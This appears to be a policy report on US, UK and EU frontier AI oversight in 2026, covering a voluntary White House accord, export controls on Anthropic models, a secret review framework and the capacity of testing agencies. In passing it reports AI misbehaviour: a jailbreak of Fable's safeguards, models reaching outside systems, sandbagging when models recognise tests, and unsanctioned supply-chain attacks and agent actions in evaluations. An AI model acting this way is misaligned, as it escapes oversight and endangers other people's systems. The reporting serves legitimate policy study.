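Anthropic rewrote its promise before its models reached the levels that would have triggered the most demanding parts, so it did not break the promise. Critics may consider this worse than a breach, since nobody can accuse a company of violating a commitment it no longer has. The company sees the change as more honest than keeping a promise on paper that it does not expect to honour. Both views seem partly right, and the fault lies in a system that lets the company decide whether to change its own commitments.

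Stelling and colleagues add that a change to a company's document does not always mean its behaviour has changed. A company might improve its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes, or correct a badly set threshold. Some revisions also strengthened or added commitments. Google DeepMind's next revision strengthened ten and weakened six, and Meta's added 57.

### The White House accord of September 2026

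On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

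The accord makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It lists four layers of controls and audits. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

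The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials, and the White House published them on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. (Stan lists SpaceX, another Musk company, where the September reports had xAI.)

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
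| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

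The accord is better in one respect than the 2023 promises, which nobody was responsible for checking. An outside auditor could find failures that a company had missed or chosen to ignore, although how much it finds will depend on its access and independence.

The accord's omissions are more serious. It creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. None of its four layers specifies a test result that would oblige a company to delay or withdraw a model. The auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, who don't have to publish them, so outsiders may learn no more than they did from the promises of 2023. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could follow all four layers, discover a serious danger and still release the model with whatever remedy its directors thought sufficient.

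A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with three other officials as vice chairs. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards.

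The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

Even people at the signing disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads this as Sacks treating the job as done.

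### Whether voluntary practice prepares the way for law

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines do not change this, because each company still writes its own roadmap and minimum standards and can choose standards it already meets.

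Wildeford made the best case for voluntary commitments in February 2025, before the accord. Like Ball, he worries that a badly designed rule can do lasting damage. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law meant to protect the environment. Full reviews under the act sometimes take more than four or five years and hold up clean energy projects. When companies try a practice voluntarily, legislators can find out whether it works before they impose it on everyone. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through industry associations that later became the basis for federal rules.

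AI safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California now requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to maintain one. California's law took effect less than two years after the Seoul summit, so turning a promise into law need not take decades. However, these rules mainly require companies to have a plan and leave its content largely up to them, which is the same problem Wheeler criticizes.

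The comparison with aviation is weaker because airliner crashes are public and the industry had decades to learn from them, while an AI company may be the only one to know that its safeguards nearly failed. Legislators can't learn from a trial if its results stay private. At present, the accord mostly tests whether companies can hire auditors by a certain date. It would be a real test of future rules if the signatories published their auditors' findings and said in advance which results would make them delay a release.

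Wildeford does not think promises are enough either. He warns that AI may advance too quickly for voluntary practices to become law in the usual way, and that a large enough disaster would leave no chance to improve the rules afterwards. He does see one way for promises to gain legal force without a statute. Courts judge negligence partly by what similar companies normally do, so a careless company can become liable for omitting a precaution that most of the industry has adopted. If most companies abandon a precaution, however, a victim could find it harder to argue that a reasonable company would have taken it.

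Companies can also face consequences for refusing, even without a legal penalty. The Center for American Progress argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies that do not comply, and it regards the use of export controls against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told AI labs to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Such pressure might well deter a company from breaking a promise. But the company cannot know in advance which breaches officials will punish, or whether they will use the same pressure in a dispute unrelated to safety.

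## Government control over releases without published rules

In June 2026, before companies signed the September accord, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two newest models off the market and got OpenAI to limit a launch. By early August the administration had written a procedure for reviewing later models, which it refused to publish. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI releases. Critics complain that officials have real power over releases and that outsiders cannot tell how they will use it, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint about voluntary promises.

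### What the order of 2 June set up

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to create a classified hacking test and choose the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The text in the Federal Register lets a developer ask whether a model is covered while it is still in development. If it is, the developer can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early, after the government has had access for up to 30 days.

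The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, though press reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the trusted-partner stage may last, so a model could stay with the government and a few favoured companies indefinitely if its developer agreed.

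The order states that section 3, on frontier models, does not authorise a mandatory licence, but this disclaimer applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. It also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that thought officials had misapplied the order could not sue on that ground.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

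On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, with fewer safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted by Axios, who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

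Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that evening. Lutnick had also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

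Lutnick's stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. Lutnick gave Anthropic no technical details. The company later traced the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

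Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing body. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since even very good safeguards might be too weak for this model. The department has not said whether that was its reasoning.

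Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

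The conditions are only partly public. Lutnick's final letter, which DW describes from a Reuters report, mentions a commitment to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's own list is longer:

- It will give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research.
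- It will help to write a voluntary standard for the industry.

It had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). A competitor could not tell from this which of the changes had been enough, or whether it would have to match them.

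### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

Before the Anthropic dispute was over, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

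OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the participants, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

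The restriction had lasted 13 days. That is short compared with drug approval, but a noticeable part of the few months when, according to Ball, a lab earns most from a new model.

### The framework that stayed secret

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the review framework required by the June order was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington the next day to discuss it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. The title quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

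Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported a leaked detail that the plan would exempt cheaper open models from review. The exemption might suit the developers of those models, but most of them could not check it because, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

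On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. ARI (2026) organised their letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but not the standards, the requirements or how the process works. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has a direct interest in the second question because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

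### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But he argues that the administration now acts like a licensing authority by setting the standards a model must meet and deciding who gets early access and when the public gets access.

Ball had reached a similar conclusion from the order alone, and he thought the events of June seemed to confirm it. His post of 26 June, FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), adds that nobody knows what a company must do to get permission. He thought even the administration did not know which precautions would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

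However, no rule required OpenAI to ask for approval. It could have legally launched GPT-5.6 on the planned day, and it described its cooperation as voluntary. The action against Anthropic came three days after the release, so it was closer to the use of a halt power than to prior approval.

But the two cases are connected. If the official's account is right, Anthropic declined an informal request and then received a binding order. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later, while Anthropic's models were still offline. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Complying with a request from a bureau that has just used such tools is not voluntary in the ordinary sense,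 so Conner and Ball seem right about the most capable hacking models. Transformer's broader claim, that a company now needs permission to release any frontier model, rests on only two cases from one summer.

Conner does not object to the government having the power to restrict a model, but much of his worry is that secret rules would allow favouritism. He writes that the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He presents both examples as hypothetical.

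Anthropic's case invites more suspicion because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. But nobody has shown that the export controls were retaliation. Commerce lifted them after 18 days, and the White House also restricted OpenAI, though it had no comparable dispute with that company. Without published criteria, even an honest administration has no good way to prove that it treated two companies alike.

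Large developers may not mind this arrangement much. Just Security argues that they could gain more from privately influencing officials than from a comprehensive law, and notes that within a day of the order a law firm was advising companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status. A start-up without a Washington office can't easily do the same.

Anthropic also had no clear route of appeal. The export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

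By then, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models could do the same things, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who would make that decision. A published rule would have settled most of these questions in advance.

### The government's case

The administration's best argument is that the danger was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable, which was available to hundreds of millions of people, runs the same model behind filters, so anyone who defeated the filters completely would gain much of that ability. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, questions much of the legal basis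 but accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in the public record.

Lutnick was also able to act quickly because he used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. According to Kessler, such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Anthropic disabled the models the same night. If officials had drafted a public rule and invited comments, the models would have remained available for months.

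Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking test, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities officials fear most.

None of this explains why the administration has kept the whole process secret. An emergency may excuse a hurried letter in June, but not the lack of published criteria months later. Officials could classify the benchmark and still publish who decides, how long a review may take and what a company can do if it disagrees.

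The letter was also poorly targeted, since its terms barred a Canadian programmer but not an American criminal. It became a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. Organisations that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks.

### What a lawful approval system would need

An American agency can use only the powers that Congress has given it. Lutnick relied on two such powers, according to Mayer Brown. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

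His use of them was new in several ways. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce normally sends "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreign national in the world. The military-intelligence rule applies to named countries such as China and Russia, so it is hard to see how it justifies a ban on Canadians. The emerging-technology statute provides for public notice and consultation between agencies. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had complied, and Kessler later testified that there was no interagency review and that he did not think one was necessary.

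The hardest legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology. A bill now before Congress would give the department power to control remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

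Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best counterargument, that access might leak the technology through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. But under export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs is not an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay calls the directive's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the authority plausible but the facts murky.

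A permanent approval system would have an even weaker legal basis without a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's power over matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to pass legislation, and they worry that the usual rulemaking procedure is too slow for AI. Mayer Brown suggests a partial remedy within existing export law: the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that concern it as a temporary category of controlled items, so that every developer would at least know which features are controlled.

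The First Amendment adds further conditions, although no Supreme Court decision settles how it applies to AI models. The nearest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s, a researcher named Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program, and a federal court agreed that his code was speech. Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which people don't read. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model.

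If speech is involved, a system of advance permission is what lawyers call an administrative prior restraint. Courts can accept one if it has four procedural safeguards, which the table compares with the events of June.

| Safeguard | What happened in June 2026 | What a statute could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval or refusal | Neither company had published criteria to follow | Criteria that developers can read before release, even if the test itself is classified |
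| A prompt decision | Anthropic waited 18 days and OpenAI 13, with no legal deadline | A fixed deadline, and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it |
| Review by a court | A customer sued a week before Commerce lifted the controls | A fast hearing before judges who can see classified evidence |
| The government must justify a refusal | Anthropic received the order without detailed evidence | A duty on the agency to give the developer its reasons and evidence |

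These safeguards may be unnecessary if a court decides that the rules regulate what software does, not what it expresses. Courts have upheld many software regulations on that basis. In such cases, the government needs to show only a substantial connection to an important public interest. A rule against particular text, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, would probably face a stricter test, in which the government would have to show a compelling interest and restrict little more than it needs to.

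Mark and Scher think a well-drafted law could pass even this test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. They may be somewhat optimistic, since Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. But they admit that some judges may find loss of control too abstract, and that the precedent fits biological weapons much better. A law that required approval for models with dangerous biology or hacking skills would therefore be easier to defend than one based on fear of a model escaping.

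## What governments can test, and the staff and access they lack

An agency that decides whether a company may release a model must be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In the United States, officials and companies broadly agree that the government needs to get better at this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and OpenAI has also called for CAISI to get more resources. The conservative America First Policy Institute says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the government lacked the "staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to see trends that a small team of analysts could have predicted.

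### What testing takes

"Technical capacity" is a vague term for several things, and an agency can have most of them and still fail. The model imagined earlier helps novices with dangerous virology once someone gets past its filters. To discover this, an agency needs people skilled at attacking filters and enough computing power for them to make thousands of attempts. It also needs access to the model, preferably with the filters off, and to the company's records, which may show that the company's staff found the problem weeks ago. Some testers need security clearance, because the facts that separate a dangerous answer from a harmless one may be classified. The test has to measure something connected to real danger, and someone has to be able to act on the result.

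The table compares CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act on general-purpose models. The CAISI and AISI staff numbers come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), and the EU staff number comes from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the EU's new powers.

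| | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's (July 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (October 2026) | 36 in the evaluation unit (July 2026) |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand it since 2 August 2026 |
| Access to company records | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand documents since 2 August 2026 |
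| Recent work | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026; chemistry test with a contractor in October | Evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | First formal requests for information, 24 August 2026 |
| Power to act on a result | None of its own | None | Can order fixes or a withdrawal, and fine companies, since 2 August 2026 |

CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Transformer says Britain's AISI has almost six times as much. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put AISI's budget at eight times CAISI's, apparently because it left out a temporary loan that supplies a third of CAISI's money. The gap will probably grow, since in October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI.

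Money is only part of CAISI's trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director. (By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

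The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials in June about reports of this (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the centre's findings could now be altered or muted, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

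Being closer to decisions would at least give CAISI more influence over them. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it in June, and that its evaluations had little influence on what happened. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

AISI also has no legal power over companies, but its work is more visible. The documents that OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published about Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This may understate CAISI's work, since the companies choose what to publish. AISI's access also depends on the companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee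 access to a model before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about the model's safety.

The EU has the opposite problem, with strong powers and few people to use them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. The office could not yet have compelled disclosure in July, but even the power to demand documents is of limited use if officials don't know which ones to request.

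The European Commission has 36 staff to enforce the AI Act, and eight think tanks have asked it for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects the current staff to act mainly on complaints. Even 160 would be few for a continent, though only a handful of companies make frontier models.

Access to classified information is harder to compare. The US government has more of the relevant information than anyone, including intelligence on weapons programmes. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that using it to test models requires clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form. AISI is closer to Britain's intelligence services. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, and AISI works with the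 National Cyber Security Centre. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Office has to get this kind of expertise from them.

### What an evaluation can and cannot show

If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, it can write one. If it fails, the testers have learned much less.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Testers who try 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^100). They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker who let the model try 1,000 times could expect about ten successes, so a model that fails all 100 test attempts could still be useful to an attacker willing to keep trying.

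More attempts use more computing power, especially if an agent works for hours on each one. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise enough. This saves money, but it can't help if the testers are using the model badly.

A model's score also depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. IFP explains that evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up that gets the most out of a model. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, because it may have solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. A score is therefore best read as a minimum, since testers have limited tools and time, and the many people who try the model after release may get more out of it.

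All of this assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In experiments, some models have recognised a test and held back. If a model does this, three hundred failures are weak evidence about what it can do, however good the statistics.

Tests can likewise reveal holes in safeguards but can't prove that there are none. AISI helped test Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past them. The safeguards may still have been very good.

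Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do instead of what it can do. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is good evidence that the tendency exists and a warning that it may be growing, but it does not show how often the model would do the same for a real customer. A model that recognised the simulation might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because nothing seemed to be at stake.

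By late November, AISI had told the British government that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### A government chemistry test

DualChem, which CAISI developed with the company Scale AI, is one such test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how it came about and what happened afterwards.

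1. In February 2025 the company and the government agreed to do joint research. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.
2. Experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier tests had used openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, because the same process might produce a medicine or a poison.
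3. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them, deliberately or by accident.
4. Researchers gave the test to about 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%.
5. The researchers also compared the models' judgement of each question with the experts'. The two differed significantly. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway.
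6. Scale published the results on 28 October 2026.

The most useful finding came from the fifth step, where the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. This suggests that developers have taught models to detect danger but not how to respond to it.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to know how much a novice gains from using a model, but a score of 67% measures how much chemistry the model knows. To measure that gain, researchers would have to compare novices with and without the model, as the biology trials described earlier did, and ideally watch both groups attempt a safe laboratory task. A model could do well on DualChem and still be little help to someone who can't handle the equipment.

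FedScoop reports no government decision that followed from the results. Scale's head of policy said that the government must analyse them and make the policy decisions itself. No published rule links scores to actions, so a company would have no particular reason to worry about a bad score. The first test also took 20 months from agreement to publication, longer than most models stay at the frontier.

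### Thirty releases a year

Even a test that works is useful only if someone has time to run it. Suppose companies release 30 frontier models a year and a government team needs four weeks to examine each one. That is 120 weeks of work a year. If each team works 46 weeks a year, the work requires about 2.6 teams, so three would be enough on average.

But companies don't space their releases evenly. If five models arrive in one month, three teams can start on only three of them, and the other two must wait four weeks for a team to become free. Testing all five at once takes five teams, which would then have little to do for almost half the year. Fire brigades also keep enough staff for their busiest periods, though a finance ministry may see the idle time as waste.

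Actual release schedules can be worse than the example. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Three teams can do 21 team-weeks of work in that time. Testing Google's four models would have taken 16, leaving five for OpenAI, Anthropic and all other developers. Some of the four may have been similar enough to share most of a test, but someone would have to check how similar they were.

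IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that price, five teams of ten people would cost $17.5 million a year, more than CAISI's funding in 2026. CAISI also has to write standards, study foreign models and advise other agencies.

### Whether a review binds without enough reviewers

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". In the example, with three teams and a four-week deadline, two of the five models would be released without being evaluated. A company could also try to avoid scrutiny by timing its release for a busy month.

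This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's proposal, but its force depends on what the law requires when the agency is late. If every model had to wait for approval, a shortage of testers would make the rule stricter. Two companies would lose four weeks of the few months when a frontier model earns the most, even if their models were safe. They would complain, and the testers would come under pressure to do a month's work in two weeks. A short-staffed agency may lead to untested releases, long delays or shallow tests, depending on how Congress writes the law and how much pressure officials can withstand.

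A law could reduce the agency's workload by making companies run the tests and submit the evidence. The agency would then repeat a few tests chosen at random. Companies would not know which results it would check, so even a small team could discourage false ones. But the team would still need enough expertise to understand the evidence and notice what a company had left out, which is often harder than running a standard test.

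### Ways to add capacity

More money would help a small agency quite directly. IFP estimated in May 2026 that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version of that work. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI. A House bill would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed its sponsors to propose. If the United States spent the same share of its budget on testing as Britain does, CAISI would receive $850 million.

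Some of that money would go on pay. An AISI job advert from May 2026, copied on Jobs Radar, lists salaries between £65,000 and £145,000 for most recruits, including an allowance for technical skill. IFP bases its American estimate on $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and says senior researchers would need more. Existing law allows higher salaries for some scientific posts, so CAISI could partly solve this without Congress. But better pay would not have kept Burns in his job, and talented researchers may hesitate to join an agency whose directors last days or months and whose work the government won't publish.

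Secondments, in which an outside employer lends staff to the agency, can bring in expertise quickly. IFP regards them as a stopgap that could not support even a minimal CAISI. Specialists on loan from universities or other agencies raise few difficulties, but someone on loan from a frontier company would be either testing their own employer's model or seeing a competitor's secrets.

Fees could pay for permanent staff instead. Dividing IFP's $84 million among 30 releases gives $2.8 million each, perhaps 1% of the cost of a leading model. Developers could afford this, but a fee for each release would give the agency a financial interest in more releases, and a small company might struggle to pay it. An annual charge on the largest developers, owed whether or not they released anything, would avoid both problems.

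Automated testing would save the most time on routine questions. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, announced a platform that grades models on private data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). IFP expects that a good set of tests can run for many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic, because agents improved so quickly during 2026 that a test that was difficult in January could have been trivial by December.

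Even with automation, an agency that tests dangerous models needs skilled people to supervise the tests and contain the models. AISI has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation. On 1 October it described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and said some of the work was unfinished.

The cheapest remedy is for countries to pool their work. CAISI and AISI already have an agreement to share research and tests, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If AISI had taken two of the five models in the example, three American teams could have handled the rest. CAISI would have to share its findings with AISI, which it doesn't currently publish. Companies would also need to know whether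 they may give a foreign government early access, and outsiders can't tell because the American framework is secret. For the most dangerous abilities, two teams working separately are more useful than one shared test, since one may notice what the other missed.

### The risk of capture

Many of these remedies bring testers closer to the companies they test, which can lead to regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Even without bribery, officials can come to see a problem as the industry does, because everyone who understands the problem works in the industry, used to work there or hopes to.

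AISI advertises that its technical staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could hardly do its work without such people. In June, Anthropic promised the American government staff and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, while HM Treasury is spending £100 million on it. The laboratory will look for biological threats and is separate from AISI, so the conflict of interest is indirect. But a government that accepts this much help has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

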